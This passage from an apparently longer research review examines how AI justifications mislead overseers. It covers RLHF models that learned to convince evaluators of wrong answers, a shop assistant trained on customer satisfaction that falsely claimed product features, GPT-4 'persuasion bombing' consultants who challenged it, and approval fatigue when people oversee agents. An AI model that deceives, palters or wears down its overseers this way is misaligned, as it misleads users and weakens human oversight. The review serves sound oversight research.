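For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the proxy rewards. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for explaining well, and many evaluators said they were unsure. This suggests that the misleading arguments came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

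### Faults in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment. When they reran the reading task, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which led them to inspect the code.

In both reading settings, the code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model in training. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–89% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model scored arguments without any of the passage, and in the task-specific setting it had also been trained without the passages. It could therefore reward an argument only for sounding right, while the model writing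 the argument usually had to guess. If the run that trained on true correctness used the same shortened passages, the guessing was perhaps not completely blind, since accuracy improved in that run.

In the programming setting, the experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect there.

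They corrected and reran only one setting, the reading task with the general reward. With the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, and replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

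In a further run, they removed the full passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This undercuts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, because the new model or the new prompts had already removed the fall. The result also doesn't rule out a problem with the reward model, because if the reward rises while accuracy stays flat, something other than correctness is raising it.

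A larger gap in the critique is that Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. A model that is right 72% of the time will mislead people less often simply because it makes fewer mistakes. But persuasive bias concerns how people judge the other 28% of its answers, and the researchers did not measure whether those errors had become more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt whether the experiment reveals much about standard RLHF, which uses annotators' ratings.

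In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They say they deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate flawed human supervision, but never prompted the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real people have no time to check a long article. They add that popular training software often cuts texts short, although the leading labs may have enough computing power to avoid this.

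The reply is only partly convincing. The original paper described its training as standard and, according to Chandna and colleagues, mentioned neither the shortened passages nor the missing ones. Also, a person with three minutes can look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. In one of the studies the reply cites as a precedent, judges had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

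Real people did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, even with the passage in front of them. This supports the narrower claim that training against a reward that does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones can produce arguments that mislead people who are able to check. The experiment does not establish how large the effect is in well-built RLHF, where correct answers also earn reward. The programming result is the least affected by these problems, but it comes from ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

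### Misleading claims in a simulated shop

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In a simulated shop, an AI assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer saw only prices. Training rewarded the assistant for how satisfied customers were at the end of the conversation. When the table did not specify whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, a version of Llama-3-8B claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. Missing information cannot explain all of the misleading claims, because when the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate still rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

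Training weakened the link between the model's beliefs about the products and its claims about them, so the model had not simply become confused. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probability it gave to "yes" when asked directly whether a product had the feature. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between these beliefs and what the model tells the customer. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs perfectly (or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means that they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285.

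The paper also sorts misleading language into four categories. It reports how much more common each became in the shop and in BullshitEval, a test with 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant:

| Category | Meaning | Shop | BullshitEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | +39.8% | +9.4% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | +57.8% | +7.9% |
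| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids commitment | +26.8% | +9.9% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | +55.6% | +9.4% |

The database agent's two true sentences about the column come closest to paltering, although the paper's definition includes an intention to mislead. Paltering also became the most harmful of the four. Its estimated harm to the customer nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89, on a scale where the best purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1.

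An AI rater, OpenAI's o3-mini, assigned these categories. When Liang and colleagues asked people to apply the same labels, they barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI rater matched the majority in 70–90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of people agreed. In a second study, people who read the AI's reasoning accepted its labels about nine times in ten, but this is weak support because the reasoning is itself an AI justification and may have persuaded them. The figures on false product features are more reliable because, although an AI sorted those claims too, it used simple categories that one can check against the product table.

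The training feedback also came from an AI. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and chose the more satisfying conversation, so the method was only loosely "RLHF". The experiment shows what training for immediate satisfaction can do, but not how strong the effect would have been with human raters.

### Rating an output after seeing its consequences

The trained shop assistants came from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which also proposed a remedy. A customer who rates the assistant straight after the conversation is partly rating a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs before the rater scores the assistant. Raising false hopes then does little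 to improve the rating, because the rater already knows how the purchase turned out. This brings the rating closer to the true reward.

Liang and colleagues scored each outcome by its real value to the customer. Buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1, buying a more expensive suitable one scored less, buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable one scored −1. In simulations with Llama-2-7B, training on immediate ratings produced an average score of −0.71, while training on ratings given after simulated consequences produced 0.18. The average was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the consequences itself, which it did less accurately.

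They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who shopped for a product with a required feature:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why collecting more immediate ratings would not have solved the problem. People were about equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's first impressions did not detectably correlate with the real value of their decisions.

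Consequences are unusually easy to simulate in the shop, because the product table already records whether each item has the required feature. Liang and colleagues prove that the further ahead a rater sees, the closer their ratings come to those of someone who has seen every consequence. For the "legacy region" column, the simulation would have to reach the next quarterly tax report, and the model running it would have to account for the report's use of the column. Otherwise the rater would see only a faster backup.

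## What makes a wrong justification convincing

Training that rewards approval will favour whatever makes people approve. An overseer with no time to check a justification has to rely on quicker cues, and may favour a text because it gives a reason at all, is long, fits together (coherence), reads smoothly (fluency) or sounds sure. If sound proposals usually came with longer and more coherent justifications than flawed ones, favouring such texts would improve the overseer's decisions. The cues mislead when a model can produce them just as easily for wrong answers, because they then lower the overseer's threshold for approval without improving discrimination between right and wrong answers.

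The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described this kind of substitution in 1986. Their elaboration likelihood model holds that persuasion can take two routes. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, which takes both motivation and ability. When they lack either, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. If the model is right, surface features will sway a hurried overseer more than one who has time and knows the subject. Kruglanski and Thompson disputed the division in 1999, arguing for a single route on which people treat both cues and arguments as evidence.

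Readers may also overestimate how much they have understood. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Participants rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain them. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) suggest that reading a superficial explanation can create the same false sense of understanding. This goes beyond the original finding, but a small experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) is consistent with it. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their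 accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Practice may account for some of the extra confidence, since the explanations came second.

### A reason, and a longer reason

People comply more often with a request that comes with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one, according to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues that Danry and colleagues cite. The second round of experiments by Steyvers and colleagues shows something similar for AI answers. For each question, the 179 participants in that round saw one of nine versions of the text, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. The shortest versions gave no reason and had about 9 words. Short explanations added a reason and had about 24–34 words, depending on the model, while long ones had about 64–115.

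People were more confident in answers that came with a short reason than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The data were over 100 times as likely if a short reason had an effect as if it had none. The evidence for an effect of extra length was weaker, with a ratio of 25.

Some justifications gave a wrong reason for the right answer. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. A short explanation for the correct answer, velocity, stated that velocity is conserved in collisions. Collisions conserve momentum, not velocity, and the carts share a velocity because they are stuck together. Someone who knows little physics may well mistake a sentence like this for a good reason.

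The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of content, because a longer text also makes more points and has more room to repeat claims of confidence. In the justifications an overseer reads, though, greater length, more points and repeated claims of confidence usually occur together.

### Adding reasons to a misleading verdict

Danry and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its verdict. They had 589 people judge 20 news headlines each, for 11,780 observations. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a verdict that the headline was true or false, and others also saw an explanation. Both groups received a mix of honest verdicts and deceptive ones, which called true headlines false or false headlines true.

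GPT-3, a much older model, wrote the explanations. The researchers selected them from a larger set with an automatic ranking and checked them by hand, so these explanations were probably more convincing than the model's typical output. Honest and deceptive explanations did not differ detectably in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity.

The regression results give these average ratings after the feedback:

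| | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict alone | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive verdict alone | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

Most of the harm came from the deceptive verdict, which on its own left people barely able to tell true headlines from false ones. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, so that people found false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. Honest explanations improved people's judgment, but by less than deceptive ones worsened it.

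The paper's title refers to a further comparison, which the researchers had not planned. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as with the spread of false news. A simpler reason may be that people who already lean towards the truth have more room to change their ratings when the AI disagrees with them than when it agrees. The comparison therefore does not establish that false explanations are better arguments.

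Adding an explanation to a deceptive verdict also made no detectable difference in a parallel experiment, in which 610 people judged trivia statements. The verdict alone made them believe false statements (3.48) more than true ones (2.43). When people know little about a subject, a wrong answer may be enough to mislead them without an explanation.

### Whether the logic holds

Danry and colleagues also tested whether an explanation's logical validity matters. An explanation is valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. "No job will ever need this column, so deleting it will not break any job" is valid, although its premise may be false. "No query has read this column in 30 days, so deleting it will not break any job" is invalid, because the first part can be true while the second is false.

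When a deceptive explanation defended a false headline, people believed the headline about 0.2 points less if the explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). This suggests that some readers noticed that a step was missing. But validity made no detectable difference when explanations attacked true headlines, defended false trivia statements, or attacked true ones. One significant result in four is modest evidence that validity matters.

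The paper recommends teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That training might help the engineer with the second sentence about the column, but not with the first, which she could refute only by finding the tax report.

Exploratory analyses found no evidence that thoughtful or knowledgeable people are better at resisting misleading explanations, although the two-route theory predicts that they would be. Participants took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone resists the first answer that comes to mind. Their scores had no detectable relation to how strongly deceptive feedback affected their beliefs about headlines. People who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so the explanation itself may have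 made them feel knowledgeable. The illusion of explanatory depth, as Danry and colleagues apply it, would have this effect.

### Arguments about everyday life

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-written arguments can mislead people even on subjects they know well, using 100 common-sense questions about social situations and everyday facts. The study paired each question with its right answer and with one wrong answer, which made 200 question-answer pairs, and had GPT-4o write a short argument for and against each answer. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for the right answer, "bedroom", called it a private space, and the argument against called it a communal one.

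Five people rated how plausible each pair was with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The scale ran from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study that used no arguments. Averaged over the two kinds of question, the results were:

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
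|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers look better, but they also made right answers look worse. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers infer that it is *only* plausible. Opposing arguments had the largest effect and lowered ratings of right answers by more than a point, partly because those ratings started higher. When readers saw both arguments, ratings mostly fell between those for either argument alone. In all three cases, the ratings of right and wrong answers moved closer together.

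These figures need some caution because the ratings without arguments came from a different study, so the two groups of raters may have differed in other ways. A "wrong" answer to a common-sense question is also usually just less likely, and an argument can fairly point out circumstances in which it would be true. Even with supporting arguments, right answers scored a point higher on average, so many people would have picked the right one if they had seen the two side by side. But an overseer often sees only one proposal and has to decide whether it looks good enough.

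An argument's word count had almost no relation to how far it moved the ratings. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of Steyvers and colleagues, because they compared texts of 9 words with texts of up to about 115, while the arguments here all came from similar instructions and probably varied less in length. Once an argument gives a reason, a few extra words may make little difference.

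Seventeen language models rated the same pairs. On average, supporting arguments raised their ratings of both right and wrong answers, so replacing the human readers with models would have hidden one of the main results.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

A bad justification can also do harm when the output is right, because people may learn from it. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified 6 pictures alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then another 6 alone, and finally described each style in their own words.

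The AI's advice was always right, but one group received correct explanations for it and another received incorrect ones. The incorrect explanations mentioned things visible in the picture but gave characteristics of a different style. The explanations were easy to check because a button in the main task opened a correct description of all three styles.

| | No AI | Advice alone | Advice with correct explanation | Advice with incorrect explanation |
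|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the main task | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Right answers afterwards, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

In the main task, people given incorrect explanations did worse than those given correct ones (p = 0.021). There is only weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that incorrect explanations also impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. People given incorrect explanations later scored 63.3%, which was not significantly below the 72.5% scored by the group given correct explanations (p = 0.085) and was close to the score of people who had received only advice. They had also improved by 11 percentage points since the start.

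There is somewhat better evidence that some participants learned wrong ideas about what distinguishes the styles, even though they could still recognise many of the buildings. Those who had read incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than those who had received only advice (p = 0.046), but not detectably less accurately than those who had no AI. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human graders.

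The false approval rate cannot capture this harm, because there were no wrong outputs to approve. But an overseer may apply what she has learned to the next case. If the engineer approves several safe deletions whose justifications cite 30 days without a query, she may come to treat that as enough to show that a deletion is safe. Wrong explanations also seemed to have little effect on people's trust in the AI. Spitzer and colleagues report average trust of 47% with incorrect explanations and 49% with correct ones.

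### Making the style more persuasive

Marusich and colleagues varied style more directly, comparing the AI's bare prediction with neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of similar length and reading level. Each participant judged 20 cases. Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, more likely to follow the AI, and worse at judging when they themselves were right.

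The first and third predictions were not supported, as style had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how well people's confidence matched it. The second was partly supported. Explanations did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but only the neutral style produced a significant increase over showing the prediction alone. The increase for the persuasive style was marginal. Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, and if anything, people followed the AI less often than with the milder versions, perhaps because they found the extreme texts unconvincing.

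Other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data and which are therefore more likely to reflect chance:

- The increase in reliance seemed to come largely from cases in which the AI was wrong.
- People took much longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations, although times varied widely.
- About 30% of people with the prediction alone and 31% with neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive conditions. This difference was not significant.

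The first of these would explain why people followed a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. But unchanged accuracy is weak evidence for it. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by only 2 points, which an experiment could easily miss.

### When the overseer pushes back

All these experiments used a single fixed text, but an overseer who doubts an AI's answer can often question the AI about it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (MIT Sloan School of Management) describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this. They used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

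When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and supporting information. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and pointed out that the consultant had provided no financial data. The researchers call this escalation "persuasion bombing".

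This differs from sycophancy because the model was agreeable in tone but did not change its recommendation. A consultant who asked for a check could easily have mistaken the extra figures for one, even though they came from the same source and supported the same answer.

The study is better evidence of how the model behaved than of how its behaviour affected decisions. Walsh quotes one of the researchers as saying that people are persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but gives no figures for how often this happened and describes no comparison with consultants who received plainer replies. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, probably counting those who did not challenge the model. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study's business problem may not have had a correct answer.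 If it didn't, defending the recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. He also objects that the study used a model from 2023. Newer models may respond differently to a challenge.

### Overt persuasion and the neutral expert tone

The presence of a reason is the best-supported cue. Steyvers and colleagues found that it raised confidence, Danry and colleagues found that it raised belief in false headlines, and Marusich and colleagues found that it raised reliance, at least in a neutral style. The trivia result is the main exception. The evidence for confident wording is also strong, since it raised people's confidence for all three models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. The evidence for length is good when the differences are large, and the evidence for coherence is limited. Fluency remains a plausible guess, because language models wrote all the explanations and none of these experiments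 compared smooth and clumsy versions of the same points.

An openly persuasive text may be safer than one that sounds like a neutral expert, though this is less clear. Readers can notice exaggeration and become suspicious, while a calm explanation gives them no such warning. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research in which people read political messages without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They found the AI-written ones persuasive for their logical reasoning and clear facts, and the human-written ones for their stories and personal experience. In another study it covers, people were more open to opposing views when told that an AI had written them, because they thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. A neutral tone would fit that impression,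 and an openly persuasive one might weaken it.

The direct evidence is weaker. Marusich and colleagues report a significant effect for the neutral style and not for the extreme one, but no significant difference between the two. Their extreme texts were also crude, and subtler persuasion might work better. The results support the more limited conclusion that a neutral tone does not protect against persuasive bias.

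This casts doubt on one remedy Walsh lists, asking the model for neutral, academic responses instead of confident, narrative ones. Such a request might make the replies less tiring to argue with. But if it changes only the tone, the errors will remain, and the overseer will lose one of the signs that might have made her check.

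## Whether overseers under workload catch misleading justifications

There is good evidence that busy overseers miss many misleading justifications. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators with three minutes per question approved 65–70% of the trained models' wrong answers. This doesn't show that the time limit caused the errors, because evaluators with an hour might have approved many of the same answers. Only a few experiments have varied the workload itself, with mixed results, so the evidence about how many more misleading justifications overseers miss because they are busy is much weaker.

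### Four kinds of pressure

An overseer's work can be hard because time per case is short, there are many cases, the shift is long, or errors are so rare that looking for them seems pointless. These pressures often occur together, but they affect discrimination and the approval threshold differently.

With a minute per request, the engineer can read the justification but cannot search the company's scheduled jobs. Her discrimination falls because she has less evidence about each proposal. Her threshold could move either way, since she might approve whatever sounds reasonable or refuse whatever she has no time to check, depending on which mistake causes her more trouble.

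When there are many cases, she has to choose which ones to check. Suppose she has three hours for her forty requests, each request takes two minutes to read, and each search of the scheduled jobs takes half an hour. After reading everything, she has time for three searches. A misleading justification that would fail a check can then still succeed if it keeps its request from looking like one of the three most suspicious.

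In Norman Mackworth's classic research on long shifts, from the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Later studies found that, depending on the task, such a decline can happen because people get worse at telling signals from non-signals or because they change how much evidence they need before reporting one. Reading varied requests is less monotonous than watching a clock hand, so we can't infer from these experiments how quickly the engineer's judgment would decline.

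The rarity of errors mainly affects an overseer's threshold for reporting one. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In follow-up experiments in 2007, rare targets made people readier to decide that nothing was there, but no worse at telling targets from other objects.

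The equivalent for an overseer is to approve more readily, and this can be a sensible response. The formula for the best threshold gives the following results for an overseer with a d′ of 1.37, the value for the overseer without justifications in the earlier example:

| Share of proposals that are flawed | Cost of a false approval (false rejection = 1) | Best threshold (c) | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
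|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0.67 | 9% | 51% |
| 1% | 10 | −1.67 | 84% | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.69 | 1% | 16% |

When flawed proposals become rare, even an overseer who sets her approval threshold perfectly should approve most of the flawed ones, unless they do enormous harm. If they do, she should be strict, but she would then refuse 84% of the sound proposals and the AI would be of little use. To solve this problem, she needs to get better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones, not just more cautious. That usually requires more time or easier ways to check.

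When errors are rare, careful checking is also less likely to be noticed. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and costlier to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable. If a check takes five minutes and one output in ten is wrong, an overseer who checks everything finds an error about every 50 minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, she finds one about every 17 hours, so on most days she finds none and her record looks the same as a careless colleague's.

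### Screening proposals on a timer

The most realistic evidence on written justifications comes from MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helps fund start-ups working on social problems. It receives more applications than its staff can easily screen. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people decide which proposals for Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge should advance to the next round. Of these people, 72 were experts (Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 were students and recent graduates, although some press reports describe all 228 as experienced evaluators.

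Lane and colleagues picked 48 of the 531 submissions at random and had GPT-4 assess each one on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the team had at least a prototype. The other two were subjective, asking whether the submission was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. To pass, a submission needed at least 75% on every criterion. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 and rejecting 28. The researchers chose the cut-off because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. Some of the recommendations to reject may therefore reflect the cut-off more than any serious flaw.

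Each person worked in two of three conditions: without a recommendation, with a recommendation only, or with a recommendation and a narrative, which was a written rationale for the AI's verdict on each criterion. Everyone could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even people without recommendations had some help from AI. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal.

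In this experiment, the AI's output is its recommendation, so someone who rejects a good proposal on the AI's advice has accepted a wrong output, just as the engineer does when she approves a harmful deletion.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI said "pass" | 78% | 88% | 88% |
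| Agreed when the AI said "reject" | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Passed a proposal the AI rejected on factual grounds | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Passed a proposal the AI rejected as a matter of opinion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The AI's recommendation alone accounted for most of the effect. Narratives made a clear difference only when the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds. In those cases, they lowered the pass rate by about another 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). Evaluators could check a factual claim, such as a missing prototype, against the application, but they had no similar way to check a claim that the proposal was weak. The effects were broadly similar for experts and non-experts.

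Narratives did not increase agreement with recommendations to pass. AI agents usually argue for approval, so this limits what the experiment implies about them. The engineer's situation is closer to the table's second row than to its last.

The experiment also did not vary workload. Everyone had the same timer, and decision times did not differ between conditions. Each person judged between 10 and 30 proposals, but the number depended on session length, and different groups attended different sessions. The results show how people judged under a tight time limit, but not whether they would have resisted the narratives better with more time.

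### How the findings changed between versions

The 2024 draft mainly reported how often people followed the AI, which doesn't show whether they were right to. Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks, as a measure of engagement, in three of the four sessions. When the AI rejected a proposal on factual grounds and gave a narrative, people who clicked more were more likely to override it and pass the proposal. 2.7 times as many clicks were associated with an estimated 33% higher odds of passing it. The draft presents this as early evidence of scrutiny. But people who click a lot may already disagree with the AI and be looking for support, and the draft did not establish that these overrides were correct.

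Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, focused more on the quality of the 3,002 decisions. They reported that people did better with the AI than without it, whether or not it provided narratives, but that narratives brought no improvement over bare recommendations. They also found that people followed narratives more when these were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria, which adds to the limited evidence that readers treat coherence as a sign of quality.

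The newest version is less favourable to narratives. TECHNIS, an innovation research group, published the abstract for a talk on 3 November 2026 by Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers. Measured against an independent expert benchmark, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without narratives, even though people followed recommendations with narratives more often. People were especially likely to follow narratives that argued for rejection, so they rejected substantially more good proposals.

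Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the paper, adds that four experts provided the benchmark and that narratives also reduced the number of weak proposals that got through. Together, these results suggest that people raised their threshold for passing a proposal without getting better at recognising good ones. Whether this is harmful depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A weak proposal that gets through wastes some of a later reviewer's time, while a good one rejected at this stage may never get another chance.

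According to the abstract, narratives also suppressed "productive overrides", in which people correctly depart from the AI's advice, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) describes this as people no longer checking. This finding and the earlier result about clicks could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The click result compared more active people with less active ones, whereas the newer result is the average effect of adding a narrative and counts only correct overrides.

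The newest version provides stronger evidence because it compares decisions with a standard. But that standard is the opinion of four experts about early-stage ideas, which is weak evidence of which ideas would have succeeded. GPT-4 is also much less capable than current models, whose narratives may be more accurate, more persuasive or both.

A separate experiment points in the same direction, though less firmly. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues found people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers in fluent prose, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The first version of their paper had "The Persuasion Paradox" in its title. In August 2026 they published a revision without the word "persuasion", in which the differences between the four kinds of AI support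 tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied the time available. Twenty-eight pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in front of them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI also showed which cells it had detected and some example images, but gave no written argument.

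The researchers measured how much the specialists relied on the AI with this formula:

weight on AI advice = |final estimate − own estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − AI's estimate| + |final estimate − own estimate|)

A weight of 0 means the specialist ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. If she says 20% alone, sees an AI estimate of 40% and then says 30%, the weight is 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

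Relying more on the AI can be sensible when time is short. Working alone without a countdown, the specialists missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points. With the AI and a countdown, they relied on the AI more but did slightly better, missing by 12.2 points.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases of automation bias, in which a specialist working alone had been on the correct side of a 25% tumour cell threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. The 280 estimates include ones for which the AI was right, so wrong advice overturned correct judgments more than 7% of the time. In another 29 cases, correct advice fixed a mistake.

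These errors averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that hurrying made automation bias more severe, because each group had only 19 errors, their sizes varied widely, and chance could easily produce such a difference.

Even the rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 may have come from less consistent estimates. The formula counts any change between the two rounds as a response to the advice, including a change away from it, and people's estimates probably vary more when they have only ten seconds. A separate analysis that accounted for direction found that the AI's influence rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but less consistent estimates could have contributed to that rise too.

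More experienced specialists relied less on the AI, whereas Lane and colleagues found similar effects for experts and non-experts. The difference may be due to the tasks, since years of looking at tissue probably help someone count tumour cells more than any experience helps someone predict which start-up ideas are promising.

Earlier studies disagree about the effect of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. In a study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people predicting students' performance found it harder to move away from an AI's suggestion when they had less time. Zong and Guo (2022) found that time pressure did not significantly affect how strongly an initial figure influenced consumers' price judgments.

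Automation bias does not require a heavy workload either. Researchers have mostly linked it to multitasking, but it also occurs when people have only one task. Rosbach and colleagues cite the suggestion that it may occur partly because the system's output is hard to verify. If so, giving the engineer a quick way to search the scheduled jobs would help her more than giving her fewer requests. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown may poorly imitate the pressure in hospitals, which usually comes from the number of cases.

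### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent may ask for permission many times during a task, for example to edit a file or run a command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent also produces plans, reasoning and reports faster than anyone can review them, which makes it harder to tell a safe action from a harmful one.

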